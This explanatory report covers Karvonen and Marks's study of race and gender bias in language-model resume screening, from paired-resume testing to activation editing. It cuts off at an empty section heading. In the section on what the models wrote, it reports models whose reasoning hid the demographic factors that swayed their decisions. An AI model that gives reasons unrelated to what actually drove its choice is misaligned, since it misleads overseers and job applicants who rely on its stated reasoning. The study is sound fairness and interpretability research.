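# Karvonen and Marks on removing hiring bias from language models by editing race and gender directions

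## The question and how hiring bias is measured

Employers increasingly use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read resumes and recommend whom to interview. The easiest safeguard against race or gender bias in those recommendations is an anti-bias instruction, a few lines in the prompt telling the model not to let such traits affect its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether that safeguard still works when the prompt resembles one an employer might write. Adam Karvonen is an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

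Karvonen and Marks found little racial bias when they tested the models with a bare prompt. When they added a company's name and culture description, or a demand for high selectivity, the same models under the same instructions favored Black over White candidates and women over men, by as much as 12 percentage points. In four models whose internal computations they could access, they edited the representation of race and gender directly. This reduced the differences, averaged over the instructions, to below 2.5 points in every setting they tried.

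In June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face claims that the software screened out job applicants in violation of California law and the federal ban on disability discrimination (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The plaintiffs also allege bias against Black applicants and women, the reverse of the pattern Karvonen and Marks found. Workday calls the claims false.

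### The paired-resume test

A firm that interviews White applicants more often than Black ones may be discriminating, or its applicants may differ in schooling and experience. To separate these explanations, researchers change only the name on a resume. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024), social scientists and government agencies have run such experiments for at least fifty years, on hiring, housing, and prosecutors' charging decisions.

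The best-known example is a field experiment that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with invented resumes, some under names like Emily and Greg, others under names like Lakisha and Jamal. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, report that resumes with White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks, a difference of about 3.2 percentage points on a base callback rate of 6.5 percent.

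A language model is easier to test for hiring bias than an employer because it can read the same resume twice, once with the name Tamika Williams (she/her) and once with the name Todd Baker (he/him), with no memory of the first reading. The researcher records whether the model recommends an interview each time. The interview-rate gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model recommends interviewing the two groups. This report always gives the gap as a positive number and names the favored group.

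Take an invented case with 100 paired resumes:

| | White-named candidate accepted | White-named candidate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-named candidate accepted** | 50 | 12 |
| **Black-named candidate rejected** | 4 | 34 |

The model accepts 62 of the Black-named candidates and 54 of the White-named ones, so the gap is 8 points in favor of Black candidates. The 50 pairs with two acceptances add the same amount to both rates and cancel out, and the 34 pairs with two rejections add nothing to either. Only the 16 split pairs matter. Write $b$ for the pairs where the model accepts only the Black-named candidate, $c$ for those where it accepts only the White-named one, and $n$ for all pairs:

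$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{12-4}{100} = 8 \text{ points}$$

A gap of that size could still be luck. McNemar's test, which Karvonen and Marks used, checks this by looking at the split pairs alone. If the name made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss, and the question becomes how surprising 12 heads in 16 tosses would be. In the form that Gao and colleagues give, the test computes

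$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(8-1)^2}{16} \approx 3.06$$

and compares it with 3.84, the value that chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty. So 8 points on 100 pairs falls a little short of the usual standard of evidence. (Without the subtraction of 1, a correction for small counts, the statistic is exactly 4 and just passes.) More pairs change the picture completely. Gao and colleagues found a gap of only 2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, but they had 24,024 pairs. Of these, 953 split toward the White name and 443 toward the Black name, which is far beyond chance.

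The test is a good measure of unequal treatment of equal resumes, but it does not measure whether the model picks the better candidates. A model that accepted everybody would have a gap of zero, and so would one that chose by the length of the resume. The gap is also a net figure. In the example, the gap is 8 pairs, but the name decided the outcome for 16. A model with ten split pairs in each direction would have a gap of zero even though the name decided 20 outcomes. Names can suggest social class or age as well as race, which makes the cause of a gap slightly uncertain.

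### Two earlier studies

Karvonen and Marks adapted their tests from two 2023 studies. For one of them, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes/no questions about whether a person should get, for instance, a job offer, a mortgage or parole. Each question was about a paragraph long and had blanks for age, race and gender. Filling the blanks in every combination produced 9,450 prompts. Claude 2.0, the Anthropic model they tested, favored women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavored people over 60. The racial preferences were weaker when a name was the only clue to race.

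Tamkin and colleagues then appended statements to the prompt, for example that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. Several of these removed most of the difference. A model can also remove discrimination by giving everyone the same answer, so they checked how much the decisions had changed. With the two most successful statements, the new answers still correlated at about 0.92 with the old ones. The average remaining discrimination score was about 0.15 on a log-odds scale, enough to move a candidate's chance of a yes from 50 to roughly 54 percent.

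They worked in log odds because percentages leave little room for differences near the top. If a model answers yes 95 percent of the time, its rates for different groups can hardly differ by much. Karvonen and Marks used percentage points, which are easier to read. But with their bare prompt, the four open models recommended between 86 and 95 percent of candidates, so some of the apparent fairness may be due to this lack of room.

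Tamkin and colleagues also warned that longer inputs such as resumes could change their conclusions. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) had already tested resumes in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They took 334 resumes in information technology, teaching and construction from a public collection scraped from a job site, and made Black male, Black female, White male and White female versions of each. They used names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists and changed the pronouns and email addresses to match. They asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Claude whether each resume suited a given job category. They found no significant gap by race or gender, but they did find gaps by pregnancy, maternity leave and political affiliation. Claude in particular showed large gaps on all three.

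Every resume appears under all four identities, so differences in education and experience cancel within each pair of versions. Gao and colleagues therefore seem mistaken when they object that these differences between scraped resumes make the effect of race hard to isolate. If they were right, the objection would also apply to Karvonen and Marks, who used the same resumes.

Karvonen and Marks cite both studies as showing that prompting is enough to deal with race and gender bias. That is a fair summary of the study by Tamkin and colleagues, but a loose one of the study by Veldanda and colleagues, whose main prompt contained no anti-bias instruction and who found no significant race or gender gap for an instruction to remove. They added an equal-opportunity statement only in a side test, where those gaps stayed small. The workshop version that Karvonen and Marks cite, *Investigating Hiring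 Bias in Large Language Models* (Veldanda et al., 2023), likewise calls the models "robust across race and gender". A small gap without an anti-bias instruction is weak evidence that adding one reduces bias.

### The design of the experiment

Karvonen and Marks started with the 120 information-technology resumes in Veldanda and colleagues' set and dropped nine very long ones to save memory, leaving 111. Most of the acceptance rates they report are multiples of 1/222, which is consistent with four versions of each resume: a Black man's, a Black woman's, a White man's and a White woman's. The rates for the commercial models' yes/no runs with Meta's company text fit all 120 resumes. With 222 pairs, one extra split pair changes the gap by about half a point. A gap of 8 points would be clearly significant under McNemar's test if the proportion of split pairs were the same as in the invented example.

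Karvonen and Marks tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. The four commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. The other four were Mistral Small 24B and Google's Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B, which are open models that anyone can download and run. Outsiders can send prompts to a commercial model but cannot change its internal computations, so Karvonen and Marks could try their edit only on the open models.

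Every prompt gave the model the role of a candidate screening agent and asked whether to interview the applicant. In one format the model answered only yes or no. In the other it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, its chain of thought. Each prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

1. A two-sentence reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal, and that the employer does not want political bias either.
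2. A more insistent warning, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, against discriminating either for or against historically disadvantaged groups, with a mention of legal consequences.
3. A request to check for hidden assumptions, and to ask whether a requirement that an applicant lacks is truly necessary or an arbitrary filter that might exclude protected groups.
4. A statement of several paragraphs on fairness in hiring, which warns that favoring candidates by race in either direction replaces one bias with another.

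Instructions 2 and 4 forbid favoring either side, so misreading "do not discriminate" as "help the disadvantaged group" can't explain a model's preference for Black candidates under either of them. Instruction 3 is more ambiguous and could reasonably be read as encouraging leniency toward some applicants.

The main results average the gap over all four instructions, although Karvonen and Marks also print each one separately. To draw error bars around the average they combined the four standard errors as if the runs were independent:

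$$SE_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 + SE_3^2 + SE_4^2}}{4}$$

However, all four runs use the same resumes, and a resume near the borderline under one instruction is likely to be near it under another, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the bars show. A more basic limit is that every prompt contained an instruction, so the experiment can detect a gap that remains despite the instruction but cannot measure how much larger the gap would have been without one.

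Karvonen and Marks varied the text around the resume. The simple context is a test prompt without details about the employer, much like those in the earlier studies. The realistic context adds a company's name and culture description (usually with a location), a demand for high selectivity, or both. The company texts came from the public careers pages of Meta, General Motors and the software company Palantir. Meta's is several pages long and includes slogans such as "Move fast" and passages on mentoring and employee groups. The selectivity text describes more than 200 applications for 10 interviews, and includes an instruction to accept only candidates in about the top 10 percent and a statement that "most solid IT professionals would NOT make the cut". Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that wording, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the main selective condition.

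The prompts are only partly realistic. They mention mid-level IT roles but, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, give no detailed job description, which most real recruiters would include.

### Activations and directions

Karvonen and Marks propose editing the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in that space, a line along which the points shift as the concept changes. To find a direction for race, one can feed the model many texts about Black people and many about White people, average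 the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The position of a new activation along that line is a single number that roughly measures how the model represents the candidate's race at that point in the text. An anti-bias instruction leaves this number unchanged and works only if the model does not use it. Karvonen and Marks instead set the number to a neutral value halfway between the two groups, so that the later computation has much less information about race to use.

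## What happened when realistic context was added

With the bare prompt, the anti-bias instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four instructions, the race gap was 2 points or less in all seven models tested this way. GPT-4o was a partial exception because it already favored women by 3.8 points. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions and added Meta's name, three office locations and the company's description of its culture to the prompt.

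| Model | Interview rate, simple context | Interview rate, Meta context | Race gap, simple context | Race gap, Meta context | Gender gap, Meta context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% | 0.7 (White) | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
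| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

*Yes/no answers, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Gaps are in percentage points. Race gaps favor Black candidates except where marked, and gender gaps favor women.*

Mistral Small 24B changed the most, while Gemma-2 27B barely changed. Results also varied widely between instructions, which the averages don't show. Mistral's race gap with Meta's text was 4.1 points under the insistent warning against discrimination in either direction, but 14.9 under the request to check for hidden assumptions. No instruction was reliably the best, and an instruction's success on one model said little about how it would do on another. With the two-sentence legal reminder, GPT-4o had a gap of only 1.3 points, but Claude 4 Sonnet had its worst result, 11.3.

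Interview rates also fell in every model, most of all in Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, which had the largest race gaps. Some of the preference may therefore have existed in the simple context but been hard to detect because interview rates were high. The drop in interview rates can't fully explain the larger gaps, though. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted about 82 percent of candidates both under the insistent warning in the simple context and under the hidden-assumptions request with Meta's text. Its race gap was 1.4 points without Meta's text and 7.5 with it.

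When Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, Gemini's race gap fell from 8.4 points to almost nothing. They report that the gap disappeared in the commercial models generally, but GPT-4o still favored Black candidates by nearly 4 points. Claude's gap was 2.4 points, which can't be compared with its earlier result because the reasoning runs used a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they added the instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, the race gap was 7.8 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.4 in Gemini and 4.6 in GPT-4o.

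Gemini's gap closely tracked its interview rate, which was 49 percent with yes/no answers, 87 percent with reasoning, and 47 percent with reasoning plus the selectivity demand. Writing out reasons may have reduced the gap mainly by making the model more lenient. A gap in percentage points can also look small when a model accepts very few candidates. Under the selectivity demand and the hidden-assumptions request, GPT-4o accepted 12.6 percent of Black candidates and 6.3 percent of White ones, so Black candidates were twice as likely to be accepted even though the gap was 6.3 points.

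The effect also appeared when General Motors' culture description replaced Meta's text. With that description and the selectivity demand, the four open models favored Black candidates by 2.5 to 5.7 points.

### Why the gaps favor Black candidates and women

Whenever the added context produced a clear gap, it favored Black candidates and women. Under one instruction, a few individual results leaned toward White candidates or men, but none by more than 2 points.

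Meta's text might have caused the gaps, since it includes a passage on wanting "as many different voices as we can get". Karvonen and Marks deleted everything from that part of the page onward and reran the three commercial models, and the gaps stayed about the same size. They also tried Palantir's text, for a job in Texas, and the gaps again favored Black and female candidates. These checks are limited because none of the company texts was entirely free of such language. The shortened Meta text still lists "Serve everyone" among the company's principles, and Palantir's page opens by asking for people from a wide range of backgrounds.

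Later audits used quite different prompts and mostly found bias in the same direction. Gao and colleagues took 6,007 real entry-level job postings, reduced each to the firm, job title, location and date, and gave each model a short structured profile of the candidate. The prompt required a one-word answer and included no culture text, demand for selectivity or anti-bias instruction. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model of the fourteen, favored White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favored Black names, by up to 3.0 points in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Two more had gaps of 0.4 points that were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and four had no significant gap. One of those four, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, also showed no gender gap.

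Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it accepted 40 percent of candidates, which left room for a large gap, but it favored Black names by only 0.4 points. With Meta's culture text and an anti-bias instruction, it favored them by 8.4 points. A company's name and a supply of borderline candidates are thus not enough to produce a large gap. The culture text may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different resumes, jobs and instructions. The comparison is also a reason for caution about GPT-5.4-mini's clean result, as is the fact that the models Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair on a bare prompt.

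Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a closer replication in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reusing Karvonen and Marks's resume data for a job at Meta and letting seven models reason before answering. They found gaps of roughly 3 to 5 points favoring Black candidates in five models and women in five, with none in the opposite direction. They suggest reasoning as one possible reason their gaps are smaller. When they changed only a candidate's apparent race, Gemma-3 12B's interview rate moved by about 2 points, compared with 2 to 3 points when they added or removed a line about willingness to relocate.

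There are at least three explanations for the direction of the bias. The most common is that post-training overcorrects. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on human or automated feedback, partly to stop it from treating minorities worse, and this could push it past neutral. Arcuschin and colleagues list this as a hypothesis but say they have no direct evidence. None of these studies compared a model before and after post-training, which would be a clean test. Gao and colleagues regard the change since GPT-3.5-turbo as consistent with this explanation. But that trend has only one model at its early end, and Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favored women and non-white people in the study by Tamkin and colleagues.

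Another possible explanation is that the models were imitating the employer. Language models learn to continue a text in a way that fits its context, so a prompt about hiring at Meta could lead a model to screen candidates the way its training data suggests Meta would. This would explain why the gaps appeared when the company text was added, but not why Gemini's gap vanished and returned while Meta's text stayed in place, or why Gao and colleagues found such small gaps even though they named Fortune 500 firms in every prompt.

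The anti-bias instructions could also be responsible, because they mention race and gender, which might lead a model to favor one group. Karvonen and Marks did no run without the instructions, so they can't rule out that the instructions widened the gap. But the instructions are unlikely to be the original source of the preference, since Gao and colleagues used none and still found gaps in the same direction. The two instructions that explicitly forbid favoring either side also left race gaps of 7 to 11 points in Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini.

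None of these explanations has been established, and more than one could be true. The bias also doesn't always favor the same groups. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) studied six small open models in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* and found that some job-ad wording lowered the scores of women or non-White candidates.

### What the models wrote about their decisions

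Karvonen and Marks checked whether the models' chains of thought revealed the bias. In the settings where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had significant gaps, they searched the written reasoning for keywords and then had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any mention of race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Earlier research suggested that such models are more likely to acknowledge what influenced them. The researchers told the model to be less selective, with 20 interviews available for more than 200 applications. It accepted 39 percent of candidates and favored Black candidates and women by 10 to 11 percentage points. For 63 resumes, changing the name and pronouns reversed its decision, but the model never acknowledged race or gender in its reasoning for these cases.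 The researchers examined more than 1,000 responses in total.

One of the 63 resumes belonged to a military IT specialist with an electrical engineering degree and about 20 years of experience. When the name was Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that the experience was all in government or the military, that the resume could look more polished, and that the technical skills might not match Meta's current needs. It then wrote that the core skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, Claude listed the same three concerns, added that the location was not stated, wrote that he might not be in the top tier, and recommended rejection.

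This pair is weak evidence by itself, because a model's answer can vary from one run to the next and the two versions differ in both race and gender. The evidence that names mattered is the lopsided count over all the resumes. The pair does show how easily the same facts can support either decision, and Karvonen and Marks suggest that this is why the reasoning was uninformative. A model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, and those steps then have a good chance of reflecting how it got the answer. It can judge a resume without them, so the text may be a justification for a decision it would have made anyway. A bias is called unverbalized when it influences the decision but the chain of thought does not cite it as a reason.

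Karvonen and Marks used sparse autoencoders to explore whether the models represented race and gender internally while leaving them out of the text. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break an activation down into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Karvonen and Marks estimated how strongly each feature pushed the model toward yes or no. Models with more race and gender features among the influential ones in the simple context tended to show larger gaps in the realistic context. When the models wrote out their reasoning, demographic features were easier to find by working back from a layer about 70 percent of the way through the model than from its final output. This would fit a model that uses demographic information midway and suppresses it before producing text.

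Karvonen and Marks are right not to draw strong conclusions from this. They had few models and many choices about how to run the analysis, which makes it easy to find a pattern that is not there. When they tried to use the method to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

Arcuschin and colleagues turned the search for unverbalized biases into an automatic procedure:

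1. A language model reads a sample of resumes and proposes traits that might affect a decision.
2. Another model writes two versions of each resume, one with the trait and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether the split pairs lean to one side.
4. The procedure discards the trait if the model's reasoning cites it as a factor in more than 30 percent of the split pairs. An earlier check discards traits that the model routinely cites on the original resumes.

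Under the 30 percent threshold, a bias can count as unverbalized here even if the model sometimes mentions it, so the results are less absolute than Karvonen and Marks's finding of zero mentions. In one version of the race test, the procedure excluded six of the seven models because their reasoning cited race too often. That probably overstates how often the models gave race as a reason, because the automatic detector tended to count passing mentions. The length of the reasoning may also matter, since Karvonen and Marks asked most models for one or two sentences, while Arcuschin and colleagues allowed up to 6,000 tokens.

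xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open about considering applicants' backgrounds. In a parallel test on university admissions, it mentioned minority status in 67.5 percent of responses, against 6 percent for GPT-4.1. It guessed one applicant's race from the name Shanice and counted diversity in her favor. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. In hiring, it still had race gaps of about 3 points, but it seldom cited race as a reason.

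Training a model to reason did not clearly reduce its unverbalized biases. Arcuschin and colleagues tested two models built on the same base on loan applications, one trained to reason by reinforcement learning and one not, and found three such biases in each. So reading the chain of thought will catch some biases in some models, but a chain of thought that doesn't mention race or gender is poor evidence that neither influenced the decision.

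### Do anti-bias instructions work at all?

Two studies from 2026 compared results with and without an instruction about gender, a comparison missing from Karvonen and Marks. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues converted 60 resumes to the standard Japanese format and put twelve male and twelve female names on each. Five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at fictional Japanese companies. Without the instruction, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average. In a second condition, the researchers added a Japanese instruction to disregard the name and gender completely and judge only skills, experience and achievements.

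Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction produced no meaningful reduction in the preference. Their figures for individual models look slightly better, but the instruction is still a weak safeguard because its effect varied between models. The preference, measured as the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation, fell from 0.38 to 0.29 in GPT-4o, from 0.31 to 0.24 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.15 to 0.08 in DeepSeek-V3, but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 in Llama 3.3 70B.

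Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. They tried a line requiring fair and unbiased evaluation, a request for reasons, and both together. None reliably reduced the differences between men and women. The fairness line also invoked the company's "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion", so it was not a neutral instruction. Asking for reasons made the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire, the opposite of what happened to Gemini with Meta's text. Reasoning does not seem to make models consistently stricter or more lenient.

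Gerszberg and colleagues also asked the models to recommend a salary. Most models recommended lower pay for women, even though they were more willing to hire women and rated them as better qualified. A model that favors a group in interview decisions therefore may not favor it in other decisions about the same candidates.

These results don't establish how large the gaps would be in an employer's actual system. A reader of the paper objected that real job ads mostly describe the job and its requirements, which Karvonen and Marks's prompts almost entirely leave out. Without a list of required skills, a model has little to compare the resume with, and its general impression of the candidate may count for more.

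Karvonen called this a fair point. He replied that the resumes, taken from the earlier study, cover a wide range of skills and experience, so most candidates would be a poor match for any one specific job. A single prompt with a detailed job description could not usefully test them all. He agreed that someone should extend the work to realistic job descriptions.

There is some reason to expect smaller gaps in that case. Karvonen and Marks cite a large 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations, and they describe its race and gender gaps as mild, at 1 to 2 percent. That study did not use Karvonen and Marks's company texts or selectivity demand, so it is not conclusive. A direct test would run the same suitable candidates through the same prompts with and without a full list of requirements, and none of the studies discussed here did that.

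## How the race and gender directions are edited, and with what effect

Karvonen and Marks edited activations with affine concept editing, a method from earlier work by Thomas Marshall and colleagues on why models refuse requests. It needs no further training. The researcher measures a few vectors in advance, and a short calculation then runs every time the model reads a resume.

### The method step by step

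Karvonen and Marks measured the vectors on Tamkin and colleagues' synthetic questions, using names to signal race and gender. These questions are not much like resume screening. Of the 70 that Tamkin and colleagues describe, only two are about a job offer, while others are about a tourist visa, an organ transplant or whether to go on a date. Karvonen has said that the models were already unbiased on this data. The vectors therefore capture how a model represents race and gender, whether or not its answers are biased.

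For race, the calculation at each layer goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the questions about Black people and on those about White people, and average the activations in each group. Call the averages $\mu_B$ and $\mu_W$.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each coordinate of the result by that coordinate's standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how much it usually varies. Then rescale the whole vector to length 1:

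$$u = \frac{(\mu_B - \mu_W)/\sigma}{\lVert (\mu_B - \mu_W)/\sigma \rVert}$$

3. Find where each group's average lies along this direction, and take the point halfway between them:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle \mu_B, u\rangle + \langle \mu_W, u\rangle\big)$$

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching coordinates and add up the results", which gives a vector's position along $u$.

4. When the model reads a real prompt, move every activation $v$ to the halfway point:

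$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

The position of $v'$ along $u$ is always $b$, wherever $v$ started, and the rest of the activation is unchanged. Karvonen and Marks repeat the calculation for gender and subtract both corrections together. If the race and gender directions are not quite perpendicular, each correction also shifts the activation slightly along the other direction, so it may end up a little off both midpoints.

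The edit applies at every layer and to every token, including those in the company description and the anti-bias instruction. The prompt always included an anti-bias instruction, so the results below show the combined effect of the edit and the instruction.

A more common way to change a model's behavior is to add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to every activation. This can make a model more cheerful or more cautious, but it shifts both groups' activations by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change. Affine concept editing moves the two groups' activations toward each other so that they meet.

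Zero-ablation also makes the two groups' averages equal, but it does so by setting both to zero. Suppose the Black average along the race direction is 102 and the White average is 100. Affine concept editing moves each by 1, to 101, while zero-ablation moves them by 102 and 100. Later layers may never have received a value of zero along this direction in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of components inside language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model.

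In preliminary tests, zero-ablation worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but severely impaired the two Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks suggest this is related to the Gemma-3 models' exceptionally large activations. That would make sense if the activations' usual values along the race and gender directions are also far from zero, since setting them to zero would then change them a lot.

### A worked example

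Take an invented model whose activations have only two coordinates. The Black average is (3, 1), the White average is (1, 0), and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The difference between the averages is (2, 1). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 2), and rescaling to length 1 gives

$$u \approx (0.447,\ 0.894)$$

The averages lie at 2.236 and 0.447 along this direction, so the midpoint is 1.342. Moving both averages there gives:

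| | Before the edit | After the edit | After the edit, without dividing by $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black average** | (3, 1) | (2.6, 0.2) | (2, 0.5) |
| **White average** | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0.8) | (2, 0.5) |

After the edit, the two averages are equal along $u$ but still differ in other directions. The distance between them falls from 2.24 to 1.34. Without the division by $\sigma$, the edit would move the points along the line joining the two averages, and the averages would coincide. The formula as printed therefore leaves some difference between the groups at each layer, unless all the standard deviations are equal.

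This matters for linear classifiers, which guess the group from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can do better than ignoring the activation if and only if the groups have equal averages. Equal averages are enough because they score classifiers with convex penalties, under which a linear classifier does at least as well on average when every point is replaced by its group's average. If the groups have the same average, this replacement makes all the points identical, so the classifier can't use them to tell the groups apart.

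The theorem is about average penalties. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can still rank members of one above members of the other. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0 and the other group's scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3, both averages are 0, but a random member of the second group scores higher than a member of the first three times out of four.

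Without scaling, a few coordinates with very large values could dominate the direction even if they carry little information about race. LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues derived, also scales the data, and it allows for correlations between coordinates. But it then undoes the scaling, so the averages still end up equal. Doing the same in the invented model would put both averages at (2, 0.5).

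LEACE also did less damage than a similar method that skips the scaling and moves the data to zero instead of to its average. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 13B, an early Meta model, the model's error in predicting text rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.26 with the other method.

They also warn against calculating the edits for all layers on the unedited model and then applying them all at once, as Karvonen and Marks appear to have done. An edit at one layer changes the activations at the next, so the edits calculated for later layers no longer quite match the activations they are applied to. LEACE avoids this by calculating each layer's edit after editing the layers before it.

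Karvonen and Marks's edit may still work. They wanted to stop race and gender from influencing a decision, and they say explicitly that they were not trying to remove the concepts from the model. A remaining difference does no harm if the model doesn't use it, and even complete linear erasure doesn't guarantee fair decisions, so an edit has to be tested on the decisions themselves. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, and used the result to predict each person's profession. The typical difference in accuracy between men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. One likely reason a gap remained is that erasure equalizes the averages over all biographies, and men and women can still differ within a single profession, such as surgery.

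### The gaps after the edit

On the decisions, the edit did very well. Each cell below gives the interview-rate gap before and after the edit, in percentage points.

| Model | Race, Meta context | Gender, Meta context | Race, General Motors and high selectivity | Race, college test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → 0.6 (White) | 6.8 → 2.4 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → 1.0 (White) |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 5.3 → 0.6 (White) | 7.6 → 2.1 (White) |
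| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → 0.5 (White) | 0.3 → 0.5 (men) | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |

*Averages over the four anti-bias instructions. Gaps favor Black candidates and women except where marked.*

Karvonen and Marks say the remaining gaps are typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, and the averages are consistent with this. The largest is Mistral's gender gap of 2.4 points with Meta's text. In the General Motors test, no race gap exceeded 0.6 points after the edit, and the gender gaps fell from 1.6–3.5 points to about 1 point or less.

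The limit of 2.5 points does not hold for each instruction separately. With Meta's text, the edited Gemma-3 12B favored women by 5.4 points under the request to check for hidden assumptions and men by 3.2 points under the long fairness statement. These gaps partly cancel in the average. Regardless of which gender was favored, the model's gender gap averaged 2.3 points after the edit, barely less than the 2.6 before it. Some of this variation is surely chance, since there were only 222 pairs per instruction. The race results are much more convincing. Measured the same way, Gemma-3 12B's race gap fell from 10.3 points to 1.6.

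### The college test

Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using names, which are an obvious clue to race. To test whether the edit would work on a subtler clue, they removed the applicants' names and email addresses and gave each resume an affiliation with either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or one with mostly non-Black students (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's text and the anti-bias instructions, all four models favored the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, by 7.6 points in both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B.

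Colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so race is not the only possible explanation for this gap. Location does not explain it, because Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta. Prestige probably doesn't either, since Georgetown and Emory are more selective and a preference for prestige would have favored their candidates. Morehouse is a men's college, so its name also signals gender, but these models tended to favor women, which would have made the gap smaller.

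The models may have favored the affiliation with Howard itself, which is harder to rule out. Many large employers recruit at historically Black colleges, so a model might have learned to count that affiliation as an advantage without inferring the candidate's race.

The edit provides some evidence against this, because it reduced the gap to between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction from names alone, in questions unrelated to these colleges. If the preference for Howard had nothing to do with the model's representation of race, moving activations along that direction should have left it mostly intact. The simplest explanation is that the college names and the personal names shifted the activations along the same direction, so the models were inferring race from the college.

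Another explanation is that the edit disrupted the models enough to wipe out small preferences of any kind. Repeating the edit along a random direction would help test this. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) includes such a test for models that interpret images. Removing a gender direction at one layer reduced how often a model called a nurse female from 65 to 30 percent, while an equally large random change had no such effect. Karvonen and Marks report no random-direction test. Broad disruption is unlikely in Mistral, whose score on general knowledge questions barely changed, but the evidence for Gemma-3 12B is less clear. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favored the Georgetown and Emory candidates under all four instructions, by up to 4.5 points, so the edit may have overcorrected.

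### The cost in general ability

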